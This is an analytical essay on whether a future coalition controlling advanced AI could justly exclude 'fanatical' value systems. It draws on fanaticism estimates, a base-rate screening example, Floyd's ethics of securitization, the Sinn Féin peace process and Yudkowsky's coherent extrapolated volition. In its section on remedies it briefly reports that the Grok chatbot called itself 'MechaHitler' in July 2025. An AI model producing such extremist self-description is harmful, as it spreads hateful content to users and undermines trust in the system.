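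The count of eight is less certain. It includes the Dungan Revolt, a war between Muslims and the Chinese empire in the 1860s and 1870s that reportedly began with a quarrel over the price of bamboo poles. Wikipedia's *List of wars and anthropogenic disasters by death toll* gives a death toll of 8 to 12 million. The authors estimate that only about half of these deaths came directly from violence. They include the other half because nineteenth-century records are poor, but for the twentieth century they count only intentional killing. Under that stricter rule, the revolt would probably drop out of the top ten.

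A bigger problem is that this idea of fanaticism comes from the worst cases. In *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, Althaus wrote that any definition "should describe ideologies that have caused immense harm historically", so it is unsurprising that the ideologies it describes have done so. The third mark adds to the problem, because anyone who has killed millions was obviously willing to use violence.

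When a critic called the method circular, the authors replied that people can also kill deliberately for land or money, as Leopold's men did. This addresses the complaint about counting only intentional deaths, but not the one about the definition. They answer the charge better by observing that some leaders had the three marks years before taking power. Lenin, for example, called for a "war of extermination" in 1906. But the authors chose these leaders knowing what happened later, and nobody has counted the writers of equally violent pamphlets who never killed anyone.

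The estimate covers how many atrocities involved fanatics, not how many fanatical movements go on to commit atrocities. Anyone deciding whom to exclude needs the second figure, because most atrocities could involve fanatics even if most fanatical movements never commit one.

*Isolating the Roles of Religion, Ethnicity, and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities* (Eswaran, 2021) tested related claims on a broader set of cases, covering killings of at least 1,000 people between 1800 and 2020, including colonial massacres and famines that governments could have prevented. Religious, ethnic and ideological factors were all associated with more deaths, even after adjusting for influences such as population. This supports the general idea that dividing people into "us" and "them" makes killing worse.

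Other results fit the fanaticism essay less well. Democracies in general committed fewer atrocities than autocracies, but Christian liberal democracies did not. The data also gave no support to the popular belief that Islam is more violent than Christianity. These are correlations, and Eswaran classified the killers by their majority religion, so a war fought by a mostly Christian country counts as Christian whatever its motive. The analysis mainly concerns how many people died once an atrocity had happened, so it provides little evidence about which creeds are likely to lead to one.

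### How many people are fanatics?

Althaus and his co-authors estimate that 500 million to 1 billion people, or 6 to 12 per cent of humanity, are ideological fanatics. They reach this range by adding up the sizes of four groups and allowing for overlap.

| Group | Estimated fanatics | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Christian fundamentalists | 200–250 million | Belief in Christian "dominion" over American society; support in Africa for violence in defence of Christianity |
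| Radical Muslims | About 400 million | Support for executing people who leave Islam, or for suicide bombing |
| Extreme ethno-nationalists | 50–400 million | Very little direct evidence |
| Radical communists and other far-left groups | 5–50 million | Guesses about how many party members are true believers |

Most of the survey data is 10 to 20 years old, and hardly any question covers all three marks. Someone who wants the state to execute people for leaving Islam may well have all of them. But an American question about whether God has called Christians to exercise dominion over society doesn't mention violence, and someone who agrees might want to ban abortion by ordinary vote. Researchers discarded another American question, about patriots resorting to violence, because it was too ambiguous.

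They find some support in older Gallup data, which implies that about 760 million adults think it is sometimes acceptable for individuals or small groups to kill civilians. That number is frightening, but it measures only one mark. They call their estimates rough and say the total depends heavily on the cutoff.

Even if the total is right, it does not justify labeling a whole religion. By the paper's figures, about four Muslims in five and nine Christians in ten are not fanatics. A label would have to apply to something much narrower, such as a movement that tells its members to kill apostates.

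### Motive or opportunity?

Another critic proposed that atrocities happen mainly because one side is much stronger than the other. The critic's examples were the Mongols, who had a very effective way of fighting, and European colonists, who had better weapons than the people whose land they took. The critic compared ideology to a little man riding an elephant that would trample just as many people without him. The authors noted that Genghis Khan came to believe heaven had destined him to rule. The critic answered that his early empire tolerated different religions.

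The authors also replied that the period between about 1990 and 2015 was unusually peaceful even though the United States had an enormous military advantage, and concluded that the values of whoever holds power matter most. But in 1994, extremists in Rwanda murdered at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi. American dominance did not protect them. The balance of power that mattered was between the killers and their victims, who had little means of defending themselves.

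The two explanations are compatible, since a murderer needs both a motive and an opportunity. Eswaran combines them in a model where two groups compete for land, one may be better armed, and hostility towards the other group adds to the desire for territory.

The two explanations lead to different advice. If fanatical motives are the main cause, taking power away from fanatics should make everyone else safer. If unequal power is the main cause, dividing an excluded group's share among the strongest parties could set up the next atrocity. The critic added that values can drift, so nobody can guarantee that a benevolent power will stay benevolent. Anyone strong enough to exclude others forever already has the kind of advantage the critic feared.

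### Can liberals and longtermists be fanatics?

An Indonesian doctoral student in sociology objected that value systems with a reputation for reason can be dangerous too. In 1965 and 1966, the Indonesian army and its allies killed between 500,000 and 1 million people in an anti-communist purge, with encouragement and intelligence support from the United States. The paper's response was that the United States did bear substantial responsibility, but that fanatical anti-communism was to blame and the American government had betrayed liberal principles rather than followed them.

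Other critics pointed out that communists excuse Stalin in the same way. The authors answered that Leninists concentrate power in one party by design, whereas liberal states have courts, elections and newspapers that can expose crimes. That difference is real, but it supports liberal institutions more than it supports trusting people with liberal beliefs. Exposure can also come very late. Suharto, who took power after the killings, ruled Indonesia for 32 years. And if every atrocity by a liberal government counts as fanaticism, no evidence could show that liberalism is dangerous.

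Longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future is a moral priority, carries a similar risk. If the future could contain trillions of happy people, a believer might calculate that almost any crime was worth committing to protect it. The authors accept this, and had already written that effective altruism might itself become fanatical. A reader who ignored their caution could draw a similar conclusion from their 1 per cent argument, and decide that even a tiny chance of astronomical suffering justified almost any measure against the people who might cause it.

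### Dangerous or merely different

Althaus and his co-authors sometimes define danger too broadly. They worry that fanatics would have "fussy" preferences and might waste most of the future's potential by opposing a universe full of extremely happy digital minds. The Fallow movement would also oppose such a universe. Its values therefore differ from Althaus's, but that doesn't make its followers likely to attack or torture anyone.

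A related dispute concerned wild animals. One critic argued that people who want to preserve nature as it is could prolong far more suffering than any tyrant has caused. The authors replied that these people don't want animals to suffer and might accept help for them if it left the landscape intact, in which case one can bargain with them. The authors would consider calling them fanatics as well if they insisted that the suffering continue and refused every trade.

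Whether a value system is dangerous depends largely on what its followers will do. Evidence for this includes whether they have kept agreements, how they have treated outsiders when they held power, and whether members can leave. Holy books and manifestos are weaker evidence, because believers often ignore the violent parts.

Whether a value system deserves the label can also change. Althaus and his co-authors think that China's Communist Party long ago replaced Mao's fanaticism with pragmatism, although it remains authoritarian. Someone who condemned the party's values in 1966 would have been right about the danger, but a permanent condemnation would also have applied to Mao's successors.

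### A screening test for value systems

Suppose 100 value systems are candidates for a share of the future and 5 of them are dangerous. A test catches 80 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. On average, it flags 4 dangerous systems, misses 1, and flags 9.5 harmless ones, so only about 30 per cent of the flagged systems are dangerous.

Excluding all the flagged systems prevents 4 wrongful inclusions but causes 9.5 wrongful exclusions, so it is worth doing only if a wrongful inclusion is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a wrongful exclusion (9.5 ÷ 4). The table shows the same calculation for the same test with different numbers of dangerous systems.

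| Dangerous systems per 100 | Dangerous and flagged | Harmless and flagged | Share of flagged systems that are dangerous | Exclude if wrongful inclusion is at least this many times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 9.9 | 7% | 12.4 |
| 5 | 4 | 9.5 | 30% | 2.4 |
| 20 | 16 | 8 | 67% | 0.5 |
| 50 | 40 | 5 | 89% | 0.13 |

The same test result can therefore be a poor reason for exclusion in one population and a good one in another. An accuser who says that the test catches 80 per cent of dangerous systems has left out the most important number, which is how common such systems are.

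If both mistakes are permanent, both can do enormous harm. Adherents of a dangerous system might torture people for billions of years, and adherents of a wrongly excluded harmless one might lose everything they could ever have had. Permanence alone therefore doesn't settle which mistake is worse. Someone who thinks only about eternal torture will want to exclude almost everyone. In the original example, excluding the 86.5 systems that passed the test would catch one more dangerous system and wrongly exclude 85.5 harmless ones. A judge who thought wrongful inclusion 100 times as bad as wrongful exclusion should therefore exclude all 100 systems, including the judge's own, whatever their test results.

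Permanence also rules out a second test. If the Concord held back the flagged systems' shares and ran a second, equally good test whose errors were unrelated to the first's, it would flag 3.2 of the 4 dangerous systems and only 0.95 of the 9.5 harmless ones. About 77 per cent of the systems flagged twice would be dangerous. But the second test would be much less useful if the same officials ran it with the same prejudices.

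Real tests would probably be worse than the invented one. Althaus and his co-authors considered screening AI company staff and officials for fanatical and malevolent traits, but concluded that most existing measures of malevolence are almost useless for this and that designing tests people couldn't cheat would probably take too long. In their survey, agreement with various fanatical statements was only moderately correlated with wanting to create hell (0.26 to 0.37, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

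### Rules for everyone

Most of the remedies in the fanaticism essay don't require anyone to label a value system. The essay recommends voting systems that reward parties for forming coalitions, and AI systems that refuse to help with coups. It also recommends that developers test models for fanatical traits, partly because Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025. One exception is export controls on advanced chips, which the essay supports in the hope of keeping powerful AI away from fanatical regimes. These controls target countries because of their governments, but they also affect citizens who hate those governments. The essay admits that the controls could increase international tension.

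For the distant future, they suggest a founding charter that forbids inflicting extreme suffering on a conscious being against its will. Fanatics might still take part in decisions, but no vote could permit torture. The charter would probably also give some protection to the fanatics' own values, for example by banning the gratuitous burning of holy books.

A rule like this could change the result of the screening example. If wrongful inclusion is 10 times as bad as wrongful exclusion, the Concord should exclude the 13.5 flagged systems. If an enforced ban on torture prevented nine-tenths of the harm that dangerous systems would do, the two mistakes would be equally bad, and the Concord should include all the flagged systems. But Althaus and his co-authors leave open how anyone would detect or stop torture in a distant galaxy. If nobody could, the ban would prevent little of the harm, and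 the case for exclusion would be about as strong as before.

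## When would excluding a value system be justified, and how can the threat label be withdrawn?

The Concord's delegates could use a screening test to estimate how likely a value system is to be dangerous, but not to decide what they may do about it. The Copenhagen School has no general rule for this. Hansen (2012), in *Reconstructing desecuritisation*, explains that Wæver thinks emergency treatment is occasionally the responsible choice but doubts that any universal principle can determine when it is. Rita Floyd has tried to supply such principles.

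### Floyd's conditions

Just war theory is a centuries-old body of thought about when people may start a war, how they may fight it and how they should end it. Floyd adapted it to securitization in her 2019 book *The Morality of Security*, because emergency measures, like war, involve harm that most reasonable people would ordinarily find unacceptable. Floyd, in *Symposium introduction*, gives five conditions for starting:

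1. Just reason: a real danger threatens, with sufficiently high probability, the survival or essential character of a political or social order, an ecosystem, a species or individuals.
2. Just referent: whatever is in danger deserves protection. Human beings do because they matter in themselves. A state does only if it meets its members' basic needs and respects those of outsiders.
3. Right intention: the actor sincerely wants to protect it.
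4. Proportionality: the expected good outweighs the expected harm, and only the good of removing the threat counts.
5. Chance of success: emergency measures are more likely to remove the threat than less harmful alternatives.

Once the measures begin, they must address only that threat, cause as little harm as possible and respect certain human rights. They must end when the threat does, or immediately if they were unjust from the start. Whoever ends them should ideally say so in public and try to repair relations.

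Floyd deliberately set strict criteria for justified securitization, and she acknowledges in her book that no real case may ever have met them. She later wrote that the Covid-19 pandemic had made justified cases easier to imagine.

### A creed that wants to punish

Suppose another movement, the Requital, applies to the Concord for a share. Its twenty million adherents believe that the guilty should suffer for what they did and that death lets most of them escape. The movement has published a plan to rebuild the minds of a billion dead wrongdoers from historical records and punish them forever, and seven in ten adherents voted for it. The Requital has never attacked anyone and has kept every agreement it signed. The chair proposes to permanently deny it any share.

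If the chair says that the Requital will attack the Concord, the proposal lacks a just reason, because nothing in the movement's record suggests an attack. The rebuilt minds are the people in danger. A published plan with majority support is good evidence of intent, though the delegates would also need evidence that such minds could exist and suffer.

Floyd's theory has a gap here. She holds that anything that isn't human has value only if it serves human needs. If a digital copy of a murderer isn't human, its torture would matter only through its effects on people. The theory should probably cover any being that can suffer, since it would be strange to protect a wetland for its use to farmers but ignore a suffering mind. The Requital would answer that its victims deserve their pain, but a mind rebuilt from biographies has committed no crimes itself, even if it remembers some.

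The members' intentions are harder to judge. Suppose the minutes show that three of the six members had agreed on how to split the Requital's share before anyone read the plan. Those three may still want to prevent torture. The delegates could find out by asking them to leave the share unassigned, which would prevent the torture equally well without benefiting them.

The members can't count their extra territory as a benefit when they assess proportionality. They don't need to, because sparing a billion minds from endless pain would outweigh even the loss of everything twenty million people hoped to build.

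The case therefore depends on the alternatives. Suppose exclusion has a 95 per cent chance of preventing the punishment, since a few adherents might attempt it secretly elsewhere. The Requital could instead receive a share under a ban on punishing unwilling minds, with inspectors living in the territory. If the ban were just as likely to prevent the punishment, exclusion would fail Floyd's test. If the ban had only a 90 per cent chance, exclusion would pass, however much more harm it did, because this condition compares only the chances of success.

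Her rule that measures should cause the least overall harm partly corrects this. The delegates would have to weigh 5 extra percentage points of risk, or an expected 50 million tortured minds, against the Requital's loss. Most people would probably still choose exclusion. So total exclusion can be justified, but only where nobody can make a milder measure work nearly as well. If a coalition could settle the Requital within reach of inspectors, it can't justify exclusion by showing that exclusion is better than letting the Requital have a galaxy nobody monitors.

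### Narrower measures

Paul Roe, responding to Floyd in the same symposium, distinguishes three ways to deal with a threat. Police can eliminate the threat of burglary by jailing the burglars, householders can manage it with alarms and fences, and a city can transform the situation by giving young people training and a way into work. Roe thinks Floyd's theory covers only elimination. Floyd accepts that management also needs an ethics, but says she began with the most harmful measures because they are the hardest to justify.

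Excluding the Requital would be elimination. The alternatives in the table are mostly management.

| Measure | What it prevents | What the Requital keeps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total exclusion | Nearly all punishment | Its beliefs, but no share | Also ends its harmless projects |
| Share without weapons | Attacks on neighbours | Every other use, including punishment | Leaves the minds inside unprotected |
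| Share without power over unwilling beings | Punishment of anyone who objects | Worship, teaching, penance by volunteers | Adherents could design minds that consent |
| Small share near inspectors | Hidden violations | Less territory | Inspectors must stay honest and present |

A ban on weapons would suit a movement that might attack its neighbours, but it would do nothing about the Requital's plan. It would also leave the Requital defenceless, so the Concord would have to protect it, and the Requital would need some reason to trust the Concord to do so.

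The rule about unwilling beings fits this case best. It would also spare the 30% of adherents who voted against the plan, whereas exclusion would punish them for other people's votes. But the rule needs a careful definition of consent. If adherents could build minds that believed they deserved to suffer, they could carry out much of their plan without breaking the rule. The Concord would also have to forbid creating minds for that purpose, and someone would have to decide where strict moral education ends and designing a mind begins.

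### From permission to duty

Meeting Floyd's five conditions makes emergency measures permissible but not compulsory. In *When Is Securitization Morally Required?* (2024), Floyd argues that these measures become a duty only after someone has tried the feasible, less harmful options once and those options have demonstrably failed. Even then, the burden on the actor can override the duty.

Some philosophers would object that if emergency measures are the best way to save people, it must already be wrong not to use them. Floyd replies that predicting they are the best option is weaker evidence that they are needed than trying the other options and failing. She also sees value in letting people choose how to respond while doubt remains, and trying something milder may shrink the threat. She makes an exception when the evidence is already clear, so a government facing incoming missiles doesn't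 have to try diplomacy first.

On this view, the Concord might be permitted to exclude the Requital today but wouldn't be obliged to until a restricted share had been tried and had failed. But a single failure could be irreversible. If the Concord let a fleet leave for another galaxy and then discovered that it carried equipment for punishment, it might never catch the ships. A trial would have to take place somewhere the Concord could stop it, such as a single asteroid, and the Requital could reasonably ask how long it had to behave well there before the trial ended.

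### Judging one's own cause

The chair would apply all these conditions to their own proposal. Just war theorists usually require a legitimate authority to make the decision, but Floyd leaves out this requirement because groups other than states can also securitize. She thinks requiring a just referent and a sincere intention already guards against actors who only want to benefit themselves.

That guard is weak if the actor is also the judge. The criminologist Ian Loader, another contributor to the symposium, points out that people who take emergency measures often deny doing so, and can then say that the conditions don't apply to them. They also claim to have no time, and Floyd's questions take a lot of time to answer. Rataj, in a 2022 thesis, adds that judging another group's capabilities and intentions is very uncertain, which Floyd's demand for a "real" threat doesn't address, so even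 an honest chair could get the Requital wrong.

Floyd answers that securitization is mostly a conscious activity and that emergencies often leave time to think. In Britain, for example, two weeks passed between Boris Johnson first telling people with coronavirus symptoms to stay at home and the legal start of lockdown. Her larger hope is that journalists and citizens will be able to hold governments to account for emergency measures, as critics can for war. Governments abuse the language of just war, but they still feel obliged to use it, which gives critics a standard to judge them by.

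This answer suits a government that fears its newspapers and voters, but not controllers of AI who need nobody's consent, since they could publish a flawless assessment of all five conditions and ignore every reply. Floyd holds that the duty to act depends on the evidence and not on what the actor believes, so the chair could be wrong even if nobody was able to say so. That gives the delegates a standard, but they would still need an independent body to apply it, like the courts that decide on party bans.

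Excluded groups could appeal to the same conditions. The philosopher Jessica Wolfendale applies them to Black Americans' resistance to white supremacy and worries that weak groups would rarely have a reasonable chance of success. Floyd replies that the chance only has to be better than that of milder options. Floyd's theory might therefore permit some sabotage if the Concord unjustly excluded the Fallow movement and ignored its appeals. The chair would then cite that sabotage as proof of the original accusation.

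### Taking the label back

Floyd's rules for ending emergency measures conflict with permanent exclusion. She judges starting such measures separately from ending them, so a coalition could exclude a group justly and later wrong it by failing to readmit it. But if everyone knows from the start that readmission will be impossible, that harm should count when judging the decision to exclude.

Real measures can also outlast the reasons for them. The legal scholar Fiona de Londras cites a resolution the UN Security Council passed 17 days after the September 11 attacks. It obliged every member state to change its criminal law on terrorist financing, and had no end date. Committees, databases and budgets grew around it, and many organizations now depend on them. Hansen notes that when a securitization has become routine, nobody has to keep making the threat claim, so opponents have no speech to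 answer.

Announcing that a group is no longer a threat may not help much either. Floyd wants a public declaration, but Hansen points out that the sentence "this is no longer a threat" still discusses the group in terms of threats. On her account, desecuritization usually happens as people begin to deal with each other in some other way. She finds four forms of it in the literature:

- Change through stabilization: the parties recognize each other as legitimate and the conflict recedes without ending, as in the détente of the 1970s.
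- Replacement: one threat fades as another takes its place. Turkey's relations with Syria and Iran improved while northern Iraq became a security issue.
- Rearticulation: the parties resolve the grievance itself. Denmark and Germany fought two wars over their border in the nineteenth century, but a referendum in 1920 and later minority policies made it uncontroversial.
- Silencing: the issue disappears along with the people it concerned. After Sierra Leone's civil war, aid programmes treated female soldiers as victims and camp followers, so they missed the support that male soldiers received.

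Hansen doesn't rank these forms, but they would affect the Requital very differently. Its adherents would gain from recognition or a settlement, but not if the Concord merely turned its attention to another creed or stopped mentioning them after giving away their share.

Wæver prefers desecuritization because it returns an issue to ordinary bargaining. Aradau, in *Security and the democratic scene* (2004), objects that this leaves open what kind of politics people return to. She contrasts a democratic politics of universal norms and slow procedures with an exceptional politics of speed and enemies, and argues that choosing between them is a political act. If the Concord stopped calling the Requital a threat but still gave it no vote and no hearing, the movement would be as powerless as before. Roe, in *Is securitization a negative concept* (2012), replies that such debates wrongly assume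 security always follows Schmitt's logic of friend and enemy. That may answer Aradau's criticism of some security measures, but it doesn't settle what kind of politics an excluded group would return to.

### Sinn Féin

Sinn Féin is an Irish party that wants Northern Ireland to leave the United Kingdom and join the Republic of Ireland. During the thirty-year conflict known as the Troubles, it was the political wing of the Provisional IRA, which killed about 1,700 people and was a real danger to life, whatever one thinks of the party's aim.

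Northern Ireland's government banned Sinn Féin in 1956. British ministers lifted the ban in 1974, hoping to draw republicans into politics, but the killing continued. In 1983 the party won 13 per cent of Northern Ireland's vote. In October 1988 the British government banned broadcasters from carrying the voices of people speaking for Sinn Féin and ten other organizations. Broadcasters hired actors to read their words, so viewers heard the party's arguments anyway, sometimes more clearly. The Irish government had imposed a stricter broadcasting ban in the 1970s and let it lapse in January 1994.

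The IRA declared a ceasefire in August 1994, and Britain dropped its restrictions the next month. The IRA bombed London again in February 1996, when Sinn Féin was still outside formal talks because the IRA had not begun to disarm. After a second ceasefire in July 1997, Sinn Féin accepted principles on non-violence and joined the talks. The British and Irish governments suspended the party for about two weeks in early 1998, when police blamed the IRA for two murders, and then let it back in.

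The Good Friday Agreement followed that April. It keeps Northern Ireland in the United Kingdom unless a majority there votes to leave, and guarantees both unionists and nationalists a place in government. The IRA finished disarming in 2005. In 2007 Martin McGuinness, a former IRA commander, took office alongside Ian Paisley, a unionist who had spent decades trying to keep Sinn Féin out. In 2024 Michelle O'Neill became the first Sinn Féin politician to head the Northern Ireland government.

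Sinn Féin still wants a united Ireland, but it gave up its support for armed struggle, and its opponents stopped treating the aim itself as a threat. This is closest to Hansen's change through stabilization, because the argument over the border continues. There was also some replacement, as attention shifted to splinter groups such as the Real IRA, whose bomb in Omagh killed 29 people in August 1998. Some victims' families also felt silenced when the agreement released convicted killers early.

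Historians disagree about why the Northern Ireland peace process worked. Neither side could win by force, though some historians give more credit to British agents inside the IRA. Sinn Féin's votes showed that it spoke for many people and gave its leaders something to gain from politics. Secret contacts let each side test the other's intentions, and the Irish and American governments helped them reach terms. The agreement also left open whether Northern Ireland would eventually join a united Ireland, so neither side had to accept permanent defeat.

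Hardly any of this would still apply after a lock-in. An excluded Requital could not fight to a stalemate or win seats, and the Concord would not need secret contacts. A long delay would also make a return harder. The agreement came twenty-four years after the ban ended, but assembly seats come up for election again, while other people might by then be living in the Requital's territory. The movement would also struggle to prove that it had changed, because without territory it couldn't show that it would govern well. To keep a return possible, the Concord would have to hold the Requital's share in reserve and let the movement run something small in the meantime.

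Sinn Féin got its hearing partly because the IRA could bomb London, which is a bad precedent. The Jehovah's Witnesses in Russia have hurt nobody, and they are still banned. If exclusions end only under pressure, peaceful groups have the least hope of return, so the Concord should set a date for reviewing each exclusion, whether or not anyone can force a review.

### What rule would you give your enemy?

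Floyd's conditions tell an actor how to judge someone else, whereas Yudkowsky suggested a way for actors to check themselves in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that an advanced AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together. According to the LessWrong Wiki's entry of the same name, he considered the essay obsolete almost at once, but the argument for checking oneself can stand without his proposal for AI.

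People sometimes asked Yudkowsky what would happen if al-Qaeda's programmers built such an AI. He thought they would most likely fail technically and destroy everything, as well-meaning academics might. But he also imagined programmers who kept al-Qaeda's morals and were skilled, cautious and afraid of ruining the future of Islam. One of them asks what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew building the same machine. Telling him to obey the Qur'an would be useless, because he would refuse. He might take only advice that he would also want them to follow. Yudkowsky therefore asks what he would want the terrorists to do, and does that himself. He concludes that each side would tell the other to distrust its present opinions and to include the whole world.

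He adds that he would delete the adviser's own name from any advice, which would leave "Give the future to me" with no content. The chair's proposal to exclude the Requital also fails, because without names it becomes "exclude whoever you sincerely believe is dangerous", and the Requital could apply that to the settlers.

Deleting names doesn't settle everything, since "punish the guilty forever" contains no names. But the Requital's adherents would have to want their enemies to follow this rule too, including enemies with a different list of the guilty. Anyone who might be on that list has a reason to prefer a ban on endless punishment. An adherent who cared more about punishing others than about escaping punishment would not be persuaded by this.

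Yudkowsky limited the argument to projects that are already afraid of being wrong and would rather not give people a reason to fight over the AI, and he didn't know whether even those would agree. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, asked what would stop everyone else from building a superintelligence by other means. He thought Yudkowsky's advice to ignore politics made this problem worse. But he also thought anyone who campaigned to stop other projects would very probably lose, because voters would benefit so much from more intelligent systems.

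Hibbard's objection is decisive against following such a rule unilaterally. If the settlers include everyone but the Requital wins control and includes nobody, the settlers' fairness protects neither them nor the minds the Requital plans to punish. The rule can still guide an agreement that others enforce. The Concord could offer a share to every movement that accepts a ban on harming unwilling beings and agrees to inspections, and hold its own members to the same terms. A movement that refused would lose its share because of what it insisted on doing, and could regain it by accepting the terms. The members would agree to this most easily before they knew who would have the most powerful AI.
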